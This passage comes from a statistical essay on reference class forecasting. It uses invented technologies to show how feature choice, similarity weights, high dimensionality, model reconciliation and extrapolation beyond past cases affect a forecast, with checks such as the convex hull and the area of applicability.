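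For T, the fact behind the concentration score would be something like "governments can police a few producers more easily than many". The one behind military value might be "governments rarely give up weapons that they think they need". Both are claims about how limits work. Under Norton's approach, the forecaster would investigate them directly, perhaps in the records of past negotiations, before refining the distance metric.

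That is good advice, but harder to follow in history than in physics, because claims about governments have exceptions and nobody can test them in a laboratory. If the claim about producers were as secure as the claim that light travels in straight lines, the forecaster would hardly need a base rate. Similarity weighting and regression are useful in the many cases where a forecaster has some reason to think a feature matters but doesn't know how much.

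### Other judgements behind the number

Choosing features is only one of the decisions a forecaster makes before calculating anything. Each row in the next table changes one of the decisions behind the kernel forecast of 24 per cent and keeps everything else the same.

| Decision | Change | Forecast for T |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases to record | Leave out E | 37% |
| Which features to use | Drop military value | 49% |
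| What scale to use | Multiply concentration scores by ten | Over 99.9% |
| How much each feature counts | Double the differences in concentration | 12% |
| How much each feature counts | Halve the differences in military value | 40% |
| How to code the target | Score T's concentration as 5 | 11% |
| How to code the target | Score T's concentration as 7 | 41% |

A historian who compiles cases from treaty negotiations might innocently leave out E, because it won't appear in them if nobody ever proposed limiting it. The resulting record overstates how often limits succeed, and the formula won't correct the error.

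The two rows on how much each feature counts are less intuitive. In both, concentration matters twice as much as military value, but the estimates are 12 and 40 per cent. Stretching the concentration axis moves every case except D further from T, which has much the same effect as narrowing the bandwidth. Shrinking the military axis moves every case except E closer, which is more like widening it. Saying that one feature is twice as important as another therefore doesn't determine the estimate unless we also specify a bandwidth for each feature.

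The forecasts are sensitive to how the target is coded, which is easy to overlook. Changing one of T's scores by a single point moves the similarity-weighted forecast from 24 per cent to 11 or 41, and the regression forecast from 39 per cent to 23 or 54. Two careful coders could easily differ by a point. Knowing the outcomes of past cases can also affect how people code them. A coder who knows that governments gave up technology B may conclude that it had little military value, and the feature then contains the outcome it is supposed to predict.

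### Features chosen by managers and by a computer

Researchers who study projects have tried to avoid relying on their own opinions when choosing features. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes two projects similar and used the answers to build reference classes from 52 real projects. Forecasts became more accurate as they used more features, but the classes became smaller and the results less reliable.

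An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, has preliminary figures. Managers in Belgium and Italy ranked the properties, and the researchers tested the six ranked highest. Reference classes based on one property improved time forecasts by an average of 2.2 percentage points and cost forecasts by 1.1. With five properties, the improvements were 6.9 and 3.8 points, and adding the sixth made both improvements slightly smaller.

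The general rise in accuracy is more convincing than the peak at five properties, because the best number could well differ in another dataset. Five properties with only two levels each would define 32 classes, or fewer than two projects per class on average, and the researchers found the best number using the same projects on which they measured the improvement.

The conference paper also warns that leaving the choice of properties to the project manager may turn the outside view back into a subjective inside view. Interviewing 76 managers reduces that risk, because no single manager can pick the properties that make a favourite project look good. But the ranking still summarizes what managers believe makes projects go wrong, so it will omit anything the whole profession overlooks.

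Another approach is to let an algorithm define the reference classes. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* (2026), a post on the AI IQ Blog, describes a study of US mass transit projects. Planners usually sort these into administrative categories such as light rail, metro and heavy rail. The study instead used clustering, which groups cases with similar features. The features included track length, number of stations, share of the line underground and rolling stock. The researcher left costs and delays out of the clustering so that outcomes couldn't influence the classes.

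The new classes had different distributions of cost and delay, so the recommended uplifts (the allowances that planners add to their estimates) changed too. The post doesn't give the size of the change, and a change alone doesn't show that the clusters forecast better than the old categories. Clustering also removes little of the judgement. A person chose to include track length and leave out features such as the transit agency's experience, and a person usually has to choose the scales and the number of clusters. The post sensibly advises planners to justify their criteria for similarity, test other groupings, and disclose how much the uplift depends on these choices.

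### Rival outside views

Writers on forecasting and AI have argued about this problem on internet forums for years, often because they wanted to forecast something with no close precedent. Yudkowsky argues the point in *The Outside View's Domain* through an invented dialogue. Plato argues that waking and sleep come from each other, so life must come from death, and souls must survive. His opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that death isn't much like sleep. Plato answers that every manager of a late software project gives the same kind of reason for why the project is special. Phaecrinon then compares death instead to a candle that burns out and doesn't light again the next day.

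Each of them now has an outside view, and neither can show that the other chose the wrong class. Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works for textbooks and Christmas shopping because much the same process produces every case, but that when the processes differ, people end up arguing about which surface resemblances matter. Phaecrinon would rather argue about the internal process, where the two sides at least disagree about something they might test. Plato makes a good final objection, that they may only be coming to agree on something foolish. Yudkowsky also has Phaecrinon admit that an inside view of something new is very uncertain and supports even a tentative conclusion only when the evidence is extremely lopsided.

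Historical tests of the two views face the same problem. Yudkowsky has pointed out that someone who compares how well the views did on old predictions about the printing press or the industrial revolution has already assumed part of the conclusion in choosing that data.

*Multitudinous outside views*, a post by a forecaster with a strong record in prediction tournaments, goes further and argues that every reference class comes from a model. To forecast whether Kim Jong-un will survive, a demographer might start from North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Someone using family history would consider his brother, who died at 46, his father, who reached 70, and his grandfather, who reached 82. A political scientist would look for other dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but there are none. The post suggests that,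 to forecast the effects of AI, the economist Robin Hanson would use supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while Yudkowsky would use the evolution of intelligence.

The post recommends consulting several models, which helps if their errors differ. As one reader replied, however, the forecaster then has to weight the reference classes, and the list of possible classes has no clear end. The author answered that a good model can make the choice of class less important. For example, Tesla's share price had spent 90 per cent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000 and then stood at $1,800, so its past prices were a poor guide. If prices move roughly at random from their current level, the forecaster needs to know how much they typically move, and can get a reasonable estimate of that from similar companies. Expressing cost overruns as percentages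 helps planners in the same way. In both cases, the forecaster improves the base rate by using the inside view to find a feature or unit on which cases are comparable.

The label "outside view" can also hide how much of a forecast comes from judgement. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed what people around him called the outside view. Besides using reference classes, the list included extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. One model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses of the phrase involved a reference class, and complained that the rest gained undeserved credibility from the good reputation of reference classes. He proposed dropping the phrase and naming the method instead. Some readers thought this too strict,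 because the phrase still marks a useful difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

Kokotajlo's advice suits similarity weighting and regression well, since both mix inside-view and outside-view reasoning. "On the outside view, T has a 24 per cent chance of a limit" leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the number. "Weighting eight technologies by supply concentration and military value, with a bandwidth of 2, gives 24 per cent" is clumsier but much easier to challenge.

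### What a written list of features adds

Choosing features still involves judgement, but one advantage over a hunch about the right class is that other people can criticise the features separately. A critic can do little with the claim that T is "basically another C". If the forecaster publishes scores and weights, a critic who accepts the features but thinks T's concentration should be 5 can say so, and both can calculate that this changes the estimate by 13 percentage points.

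Another advantage is that the same rule has to apply to every target. Suppose an advocate of treaties wants high forecasts for both T and a second new technology, U, which has a concentration of 3 and a military value of 2. Concentration alone gives 49 per cent for T but only 10 per cent for U, while military value alone gives 49 per cent for U. An advocate who argues from hunches can talk about producers for T and weapons for U, and few people will notice. But an advocate who has committed to using concentration has to accept 10 per cent for U as well as 49 per cent for T.

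Committing to features in advance also limits the search for a convenient answer. Ten candidate features can be combined in 1,023 ways, and somebody who tries them all will probably find a combination that supports almost any forecast. Committing in advance gives only partial protection when the past cases are famous, because the forecaster choosing the features usually already knows which technologies came under a limit. It helps if one group proposes the features and another scores the cases without knowing which forecast the features are meant to support.

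## Can the data choose the features and the distance?

Once the features are listed, someone still has to decide how much each one should count. Gilboa and colleagues propose estimating these weights from the past cases, by finding the ones that would have forecast those cases best. If the method worked for technologies, people who disagreed about how much weight to give supply concentration and military value could settle the question by calculation.

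### Fitting the weights to the record

With m features, the distance between cases i and j is

dᵢⱼ = √[w₁(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + … + wₘ(xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)²],

where xᵢ₁ is case i's score on the first feature and w₁ is that feature's weight. The similarity of the two cases is sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ). A feature with a weight of 0 drops out, while a very large weight rules out cases that differ on that feature even slightly.

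To test a set of weights, the forecaster removes one past case, forecasts it from the others, and does the same for every case in turn. The forecast for case i is

ŷᵢ = Σ sᵢⱼyⱼ / Σ sᵢⱼ, summing over every j except i.

The best weights are those with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the outcome of case i and ŷᵢ is the prediction for it based on the other cases. Each case must be left out of its own prediction, because otherwise a forecaster could get a perfect score by treating each case as similar only to itself.

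The table shows the results of this test on the eight invented technologies. The test uses the Gaussian kernel with a separate bandwidth h for each feature, where a narrow bandwidth is equivalent to a large weight (w = 1/(2h²)).

| Bandwidth for concentration | Bandwidth for military value | Sum of squared errors | Forecast for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ignored | 2 | 3.19 | 28% |
| Feature ignored | Feature ignored | 2.45 | 37.5% |
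| 2 | 2 | 1.65 | 24% |
| 2.5 | Feature ignored | 1.51 | 46% |
| 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.32 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.11 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1% |

Military value alone, at a bandwidth of 2, gives larger errors than using no features. Concentration alone reduces the errors by more than a third, which gives some support to the forecaster who cares mainly about producers. Using both features can reduce them further. A search that starts from moderate bandwidths and improves them in small steps will stop near 1.8 and 3.5, where the forecast for T is 37 per cent. But much narrower bandwidths fit better, and the sum keeps falling towards 1 as they shrink. At very narrow bandwidths, T's forecast comes almost entirely from technology C and is close to zero.

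That last forecast for T is hard to trust because the best-fitting weights base it on C, the one past case they get completely wrong. The technologies nearest to C all came under a limit, so the method forecasts a limit for C with near certainty, but C never had one. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from C.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that a probability estimated in this way is objective. Mary, the patient considering an operation, would need a statistician to choose the form of the similarity function and the measure of error, but not a doctor's opinion about which features matter. An inexperienced doctor could use the result as well as an expert.

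They add that statistics is never fully objective, because a statistician's choices affect the results. This problem seems more serious with a small record than they suggest. The calculation can select only from the features that somebody decided to record. In the table, switching from a moderate to a narrow bandwidth changes the forecast from 37 per cent to 1 per cent.

Estimating the weights also undermines the original argument for using a weighted average. That argument relied on the concatenation axiom, which implies that the relative weight of two past cases can't depend on the other cases in the record. But when a forecaster estimates the similarity function from the record, each new case can change the weights of all the old ones.

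Gilboa and colleagues admit the conflict. They point out that a doctor may suddenly notice what a large group of cases has in common, and that even without such an insight, a growing record makes it sensible to rely on closer cases. They propose updating the similarity function only from time to time, so that the axiom holds between updates, but they call this "rather awkward". Forecasters can still use the method and judge it by its accuracy, like any other statistical technique, but they can't claim that the axioms justify it.

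### Boiling water and revolutions

Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, ask when two people who study the same record will arrive at the same similarity function. They add a small cost c for each feature with a positive weight, so the score to minimise becomes

mean squared error + c × number of features used.

There may be no best set of weights, only a series of sets that keeps improving, as in the table above. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore study every set whose score is within a small margin of the lowest possible.

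They prove that people will nearly agree under fairly demanding conditions. The number of features is fixed, the outcome is a continuous function of those features, and the past cases are independent and cover the whole range of possible scores. With enough cases and a low enough penalty per feature, the near-best sets of weights will almost certainly use all the features that matter and no others. Two people may choose different weights, but all the weights will be large, so both will rely on past cases very close to the target and make nearly the same forecast. Neither needs to know the function or even suspect that one exists.

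The opposite result holds for records with many features and relatively few cases, even if the outcome doesn't depend on the features at all. For any sufficiently long record, the near-best sets of features almost certainly conflict once the number of features is large enough. Two people can then fit the record with different groups of features, while no near-best set includes both groups.

To see how this happens, suppose that a forecaster invents yes-or-no features for the eight technologies and scores each one by tossing a coin. A feature has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the three technologies that came under a limit from the other five, so about four of 500 such features will fit all eight past cases perfectly. T's score on each feature is also a coin toss, so some of the four may give T a 100 per cent chance of a limit while others give it zero. Nobody would use two of them together,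 because the second makes the model more complex and can't improve a perfect fit. If the forecaster accepts getting at least seven of the eight right, about one random feature in 14 will do.

Argenziano and Gilboa contrast predicting whether water will boil with predicting whether a revolution will succeed. Experimenters can boil water as often as they like, and only a few conditions, such as temperature and air pressure, are likely to matter. They therefore converge on a boiling point of 100 degrees, corrected for pressure, and ignore details such as who runs the experiment. Researchers can't run more revolutions to get more data, and they keep suggesting new military, economic and sociological variables that might explain past ones. As a result, experts who know the same history can disagree about the next revolution without any of them having made a mistake.

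Limits on technologies are more like revolutions than like boiling water. The theorem doesn't establish how many features are too many for a record of a given length, but the coin tosses suggest that with eight cases even a few are too many.

Similarity weighting is harder to overfit than regression. A regression with as many features as cases can usually fit the record perfectly, even if all the features are irrelevant. Similarity weighting can forecast a past case only from the outcomes of other cases. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that if a record has just two cases with opposite outcomes, each forecast will be completely wrong whatever features the forecaster adds. The coin-toss features show that similarity weighting can still overfit when there are only eight cases.

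### Searching for the best features

Even if one set of features is clearly the best, it may be hard to find. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that finding the best similarity function is NP-complete, which means that no known method always stays fast as the problem grows. The difficulty comes from the fixed penalty per feature, which forces the forecaster to compare separate combinations of features. Without that penalty, the problem may be easier.

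Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Fact-Free Learning*, had already proved a similar result for regression. Deciding whether any k of the available features can explain a given share of the variation in the outcome is also NP-complete. Their example is choosing the best 13 features out of 100. There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ combinations, so a computer running 10 million regressions a second would need more than 22 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster would need about eight days, but would need about 1,700 years to choose 20 features. Some methods can avoid trying every combination in many cases, but no known method always does so efficiently.

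Checking a suggested feature is much easier than finding it. Aragones and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation in which Ann says that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks for examples of wars between two democracies. Ann can think only of the War of 1812 between England and the United States, which Bob sets aside as a colonial war, and she concedes that Russia may be less dangerous than she thought. Bob gave her no new facts about wars, but suggested sorting the ones she already knew by type of government instead of by date and place, as she had done.

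Most people begin with a theory about what matters and then add, drop or replace a feature or two, rather than searching every combination. Aragones and colleagues note that this search can get stuck on a set that no small change improves, just as the search over bandwidths got stuck near 1.8 and 3.5. Two people who begin with different theories may therefore never arrive at the same features.

For records of major technologies, computing time is probably the smaller problem. With ten candidate features, a laptop can try every combination almost instantly, and Aragones and colleagues accept that people can solve small problems like this. But the search may find several combinations that fit about equally well, and it can't find a feature nobody has thought to record.

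### Why using every feature doesn't help

A forecaster often can't avoid the choice by recording everything and giving every feature the same weight. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) show in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the distance from the target to its nearest case approaches the distance to its farthest case as the number of features grows. If all past cases are about equally far away, their similarity weights are nearly equal too, and the forecast is close to the overall base rate. A narrower bandwidth can make the weights unequal again, but only by magnifying tiny differences in distance.

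The reason is that a distance adds up many separate differences. A case may be close to the target on one feature, but over many unrelated features the close scores and the distant ones average out. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives an approximate formula for the spread of distances as a share of the average distance:

relative spread ≈ σ / (2μ√m).

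Here m is the number of features, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference between two cases on one feature. If the features are independent and follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 0.71/√m. The spread is therefore about 50 per cent of the average distance with two features, 22 per cent with ten and 7 per cent with a hundred.

Beyer and colleagues measured the effect with a million points scattered at random. The farthest point was roughly ten million times as far from the target as the nearest one when there was one feature, but only four times as far when there were 20. Adding more past cases therefore restores the contrast between near and far cases only slowly.

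The same thing would happen to the eight technologies. On the two original features, E is 2 points from T and H is 7.1 points away, about 3.5 times as far. Suppose someone adds ten irrelevant features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, about the same spread as the real ones. Each new feature adds an average of 18 to every squared distance, so the typical distances become 13.6 for E and 15.2 for H. Chance differences on the new features are larger than the remaining gap, and in about three out of ten such records H would be closer to T than E is.

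When distances bunch together like this, a few points can also become the nearest neighbours of many others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls these points nuisance hubs and warns that they need not be meaningfully close to the others. If the same past technology keeps topping the list for different new technologies, a forecaster should suspect a hub before concluding that the old technology is a universal precedent.

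Extra features do less harm when they are correlated. Beyer and colleagues also generated points with up to 100 features that were all combinations of two underlying quantities, and distances varied about as much as they did with two features. Features of technologies are probably correlated a good deal, since cost, size and the number of producers tend to go together. This may be why Theising's sales forecasts improved after he condensed many company features into a few combinations. Distances can also remain useful when past cases form tight clusters and the target falls inside one, but a technology that people call unprecedented is unlikely to fall inside a cluster.

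### When two models disagree about many people

Forecasters with large populations can also accept that several models fit the record and use the disagreements between those models to improve them. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), imagine a hospital that wants to predict which patients will have to return within 12 weeks of going home. Two models might be equally accurate overall but give very different forecasts for many of the same patients. The hospital might use those forecasts to decide who gets home visits from a nurse, so the choice of model could matter a lot to the patients.

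*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes a remedy called Reconcile. The hospital finds the patients for whom the two forecasts differ by more than some margin, such as 5 percentage points. It splits them into those with a higher forecast from the first model and those with a lower one, since the two kinds of disagreement could otherwise cancel out. It then takes a large enough group and compares each model's average forecast with the share of those patients who returned.

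Suppose the group is 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients, and the first model's forecasts for them average 40 per cent while the second model's average 20 per cent. At least one of these averages must be wrong by 10 points or more, whatever share of the group returned. If 22 per cent returned, the first model's average was 18 points too high. The hospital then subtracts 18 points from that model's forecast for everyone in the group, which lowers its mean squared error over all patients by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003.

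The hospital then looks for disagreements between the corrected models and repeats the process. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. By then the two models rarely differ by more than the chosen margin.

The procedure only has to estimate average outcomes in large groups, so the amount of data it needs depends on how closely the models have to agree, not on the number of features. This is a great advantage over empirical similarity. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two reasonably accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 per cent of people, with 95 per cent confidence.

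Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the procedure on five datasets on subjects such as income, credit and crime. It finished within seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, although the theoretical limit averaged more than 2,800. Disagreements of more than 20 percentage points disappeared in nearly all the runs, and the models generally became more accurate.

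But two models can agree and both be wrong about a particular person. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled more than two models, the order affected the accuracy of the result, and in some tests a simple average of the models' predictions had smaller errors.

Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's suggestion that deep neural networks might settle the forecast for one individual. They point out that equally accurate networks often give the same person different forecasts. Reconcile can't settle an individual's forecast either.

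Target T shows why the data cannot yield a single forecast. The kernel forecast is 24 per cent and the regression forecast is 39 per cent, but T is the only member of its group, so there will be only one outcome to test them against. A limit would favour the regression by odds of only 1.6 to 1, while no limit would favour the kernel by about 1.2 to 1. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling rates of 24 and 39 per cent apart at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a forecaster would need the outcomes of about 70 technologies like T.

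A forecaster could instead test both methods on hundreds of other questions, about companies, conflicts or clinical trials, and see which is more accurate. This would be worth doing because it could expose a consistently overconfident method. But Reconcile's guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same population as the data. Using the results to choose a forecast for T would still involve choosing a reference class, because it would mean assuming that T belongs with those other questions.

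## What happens when the new case lies outside the range of past cases?

Target T lies within the range of the past technologies on both supply concentration and military value. Many new cases fall outside the range of the past cases they are compared with.

Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which their own formula fails. Suppose a forecaster has many past cases at each score from 1 to 4 on a single feature. The outcome occurred in 10 per cent of the cases that scored 1, 20 per cent at 2, 30 per cent at 3 and 40 per cent at 4. The new case scores 5. Most people would notice the trend and forecast 50 per cent, and a linear regression gives the same answer. A similarity-weighted average can't go above 40 per cent, because no average of the four rates can exceed the highest one. With equal numbers of cases at each score, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives 38 per cent.

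Gilboa and colleagues explain that the formula only compares the new case directly with past cases, whereas a trend is a rule the forecaster infers from past cases and then applies to new ones. A rule can cover cases unlike any in the record, but the record doesn't show where the rule stops being true. For example, the line that gives 50 per cent at a score of 5 gives an impossible 110 per cent at a score of 11.

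### A technology beyond the record

A second new technology, N, scores 14 on supply concentration and 7 on military value, the same military value as T. Supply concentration among the eight past technologies ranges from 1 (H) to 9 (A), a span of 8 points, so N lies 5 points above the highest past score.

Least squares gives N a 163 per cent chance of a binding limit, while the Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 2 gives 97 per cent. The table shows how much weight each method puts on each past outcome.

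| Technology | Concentration | Binding limit | Regression weight for N | Kernel weight for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | yes | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| B | 8 | yes | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| C | 7 | no | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| D | 6 | yes | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| E | 4 | no | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| F | 3 | no | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| G | 2 | no | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| H | 1 | no | −0.45 | 0.00 |

A regression's implied weights add up to 1, and averaging the past cases' scores with those weights gives exactly the target's scores. No average of the past technologies with positive weights can reach N's concentration of 14, so the regression gives A to D a total weight of 2.02 and E to H a total of −1.02. H is the technology least like N, yet its outcome has more influence on the forecast than C's. Because H's weight is negative, the forecast for N would fall by 45 points, to 118 per cent, if H had come under a limit. That makes sense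 only if the straight line is right, in which case a limit on a technology with many producers would be evidence that concentration matters less.

Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression*, show how badly extrapolation can distort a regression estimate. In their made-up data, a health insurance plan cut spending by about $1,500 a person in a randomised experiment. In a parallel dataset without randomisation, the people who enrolled were much poorer on average than those who didn't. A linear regression that adjusted for income and hospital visits put a very large negative weight on one uninsured person with an income of $264,000, and estimated that the plan raised spending by $147.

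Negative weights also make a forecast noisier. For N the squared weights add up to 1.48, compared with 1 for a guess copied from a single past case, so the regression forecast is less precise than that guess. The usual formula for effective sample size gives 0.67 of a case. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta find such fractions hard to interpret and suggest ignoring the minus signs, which keeps the result between 1 and the number of cases. Their version gives 6.2 for N, higher than the 5.6 for T. This number measures how evenly influence is spread across the cases, not how precise the forecast is.

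The kernel's forecast of 97 per cent rests almost entirely on A, although it looks more sensible. Its effective sample size is 1.15 cases, and if A had not come under a limit, the forecast would be 4 per cent. The weighted averages of the past scores are 8.9 for concentration and 7.8 for military value, so the figure is in effect a forecast for a technology much like A. This can't be seen from the forecast alone, because the formula divides by the total weight. That total is 0.04 for N and 1.72 for T, so a forecaster who prints it beside the forecast will at least see that N has no close match.

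### Why a logistic curve hides the problem

A forecast of 163 per cent is obviously wrong, and many forecasters would switch to logistic regression. With Firth's penalty, which keeps the slopes finite, that method gives N a 99 per cent chance of a limit. This probability is possible, but it still depends on the assumption that concentration keeps having the same effect for 5 points beyond the highest score on record.

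The eight cases can't test that assumption. Suppose one forecaster thinks the effect continues above a concentration of 9, another thinks it levels off there, and a third thinks it reverses with equal strength. Their three models make identical forecasts for A to H, since none of these scores above 9.

| Effect of concentration above 9 | Linear forecast for N | Logistic forecast for N |
|---|---|---|
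| Continues | 163% | 99% |
| Levels off | 85% | 80% |
| Reverses | 8% | 9% |

The logistic curve replaces the impossible 163 per cent in the top row with 99 per cent, but the three forecasts still range from 9 to 99 per cent. The change is worse in one respect, because a forecaster can see that 163 per cent is an error but may mistake 99 per cent for well-founded confidence.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, call this model dependence: the answer comes from the choice of model more than from the data. They prove that it can grow with distance. Suppose two models agree at some point in the data, and their slopes are never steeper than L₁ and L₂. Then their forecasts for a target at distance d from that point can differ by at most

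(L₁ + L₂) × d.

In the linear column, the "continues" and "reverses" models diverge at a concentration of 9, after which their slopes are 0.155 in opposite directions, so the gap between them grows by 0.31 per point of concentration. N is 5 points above 9, so the limit on the gap is 0.31 × 5, or 155 percentage points, which matches the difference between 163 and 8 per cent. At a concentration of 10, the models could differ by only 31 percentage points.

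Confidence intervals don't show how much a forecast depends on the choice of model. The usual 95 per cent interval around the linear forecast for N runs from 74 to 252 per cent, yet still excludes the 8 per cent forecast by a model that fits the past equally well. King and Zeng point out that such intervals assume the model is correct, however far the target is from the data. They also warn against searching for a better model, because every test of fit uses cases from inside the range, where the candidate models agree. In their view "some questions cannot be answered from some data sets", and only better data, better theory or a different question will help.

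### Checking whether a target is outside

N is easy to recognise as outside the record because its concentration is higher than any past score. Unusual combinations of features are harder to spot. A technology with a concentration of 9 and a military value of 2 would be within the past range on both features, but no past technology combines such a concentrated supply with so little military value. The linear regression gives this technology a 126 per cent chance of a limit.

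King and Zeng's test for such cases uses the convex hull, which is the region that averages of past cases can reach. With two features, it is the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around the points on a graph. To test a target with scores x, the forecaster looks for weights g₁ to gₙ that satisfy

g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ = x, with every gᵢ ≥ 0 and g₁ + … + gₙ = 1.

The target is inside the convex hull of the past cases if some set of non-negative weights, adding up to 1, gives those cases average scores that match the target's. Forecasting for the target is then interpolation, and otherwise it is extrapolation. With many features, mapping the whole hull would take far too long, but standard linear programming software can look for the weights in seconds. A regression can give some past cases negative weights even when the target is inside the hull. When the target is outside, any weights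 that add up to 1 and match its scores must include negative ones.

King and Zeng applied the test to a large body of research on the effects of democracy. Their data recorded features such as trade, infant mortality and population density for countries year by year. For each full democracy, they checked whether the same country as an autocracy would fall inside the hull, and they did the reverse for each autocracy. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, and Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside. Only 28 per cent of the 5,814 hypothetical cases were inside. Studies that used similar features had therefore relied mostly on extrapolation, whatever outcome they studied, and often nobody had noticed.

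The hull test gives only a yes or no, and a target can be inside the hull but in a large gap between cases. King and Zeng therefore also count the cases near the target, using a distance devised by the statistician John Gower. For each feature, divide the difference between two cases by the range of past scores, then average over the features:

distance = (1/K) × Σ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ| / rₖ,

where K is the number of features and rₖ is the range of feature k. A distance of 0.3 means that two cases are 30 per cent of the way across the data from each other. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count a case as near if it is closer than roughly the average distance between pairs of past cases. That average is 0.47 for the eight technologies. Six of them are closer than that to T, but only A is that close to N.

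Mahalanobis distance from the average of the past cases is another measure, and it has a direct link to the precision of a regression. If D² is the squared distance for the target, the sum of the squared regression weights is

1/n + D²/(n − 1).

D² is 0.4 for T and 9.5 for N. The highest value among the eight past technologies is 2.5, for G. Because D² measures distance from the centre of the data, it also doesn't detect gaps in the middle.

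The area of applicability, which Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed for environmental maps, uses the nearest past case instead. Mapmakers often fit a machine learning model to field samples and then use it to colour in the whole world. One global map of soil worms made predictions for central Africa without a single sample from there. Meyer and Pebesma put each feature on a common scale, multiply it by its importance in the fitted model, and calculate

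dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest past case / average distance between past cases.

They then calculate the same index for each past case, using its distance to the nearest case that was not held out with it in cross-validation. A new place is inside the area of applicability if its index is no higher than a threshold set from these values. The 2020 version sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. The 2021 version uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on a software package for checking spatial models.

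Inside the area, the forecaster's cross-validation error should still apply on average. Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true values everywhere. The errors of their random forests matched the cross-validation errors almost exactly inside the area and were considerably larger outside it. In their example, the spread among the predictions of a forest's trees, which many mapmakers use to judge uncertainty, stayed the same width however far the prediction went beyond the data.

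If the two features are equally important, every past case in the eight-technology example has an index of 0.40, so both thresholds are 0.40. T is just inside the area and N is far outside it. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a related measure, the number of past cases within the threshold distance of the target.

| Check | T | N |
|---|---|---|
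| Inside the convex hull | yes | no |
| Past cases closer than the average pair (Gower distance) | 6 | 1 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance from the average | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Dissimilarity index (threshold 0.40) | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Past cases within the threshold distance | 2 | 0 |

All these checks depend on which features the forecaster recorded. If the forecaster drops concentration, N looks like an ordinary technology with a military value of 7, well inside the past range. The kernel forecast falls from 97 to 28 per cent, and no check gives a warning. Adding features makes new cases more likely to fall outside the hull. Eight cases can span at most seven dimensions, so with eight or more continuous features almost any new technology would be outside it. A claim that a technology is or isn't unprecedented therefore means little unless the person making it lists the features used.

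### Climates with no modern counterpart

Ecologists face this problem when they forecast where a species will live. They often relate its present range to features of the climate, such as summer heat and winter rain, and apply the result to the expected future climate. *The projection of species distribution models and the problem of non-analog climate* (Fitzpatrick and Hargrove, 2009) cites an estimate that by 2100 a quarter or more of the Earth's land may have a climate that exists nowhere today. Such climates are likely to appear mainly in regions that are now rich in species.

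John Williams and Stephen Jackson argued in 2007 that as the last ice age ended, parts of North America had climates unlike any modern one, and that plants grew there in combinations that no longer exist. They warned that models fitted to present conditions could fail in new climates, and called for ecologists to test those models on conditions unlike today's.

*Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* (2025) reports a test of this kind, comparing fossil pollen with models' estimates of where fir, beech and two groups of oaks grew over roughly the past 12,000 years. Some models used correlations between species and climate, while others represented how climate affects a tree's survival, growth and reproduction. The models with biological processes did better in the climates least like the twentieth century's, even when the researchers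 fitted them in the same way as the correlations, to records of where the trees grow. The advantage therefore seems to come from the processes in the models rather than from how they were fitted.

This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism helps with extrapolation, at least for trees. But biologists can study how frost damages a bud in a greenhouse, and nobody can run a comparable experiment on how governments respond to a technology with very few producers.

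### Putting a price on negative weights

Forecasters don't have to choose between unlimited extrapolation and none. Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, propose a method that allows negative weights but charges for them. It chooses the weights w₁ to wₙ that minimise

‖Σwᵢxᵢ − x‖² + λ Σwᵢ² + γ Σ|wᵢ| ‖xᵢ‖^α,

where the last sum covers only the cases with negative weights. The opening term is the mismatch between the blend of past cases and the target. The λ term discourages uneven weights, which make the forecast noisy. The γ term is the charge for extrapolation. It rises with ‖xᵢ‖, the distance of a past case from the centre of the data, and α sets how fast it rises.

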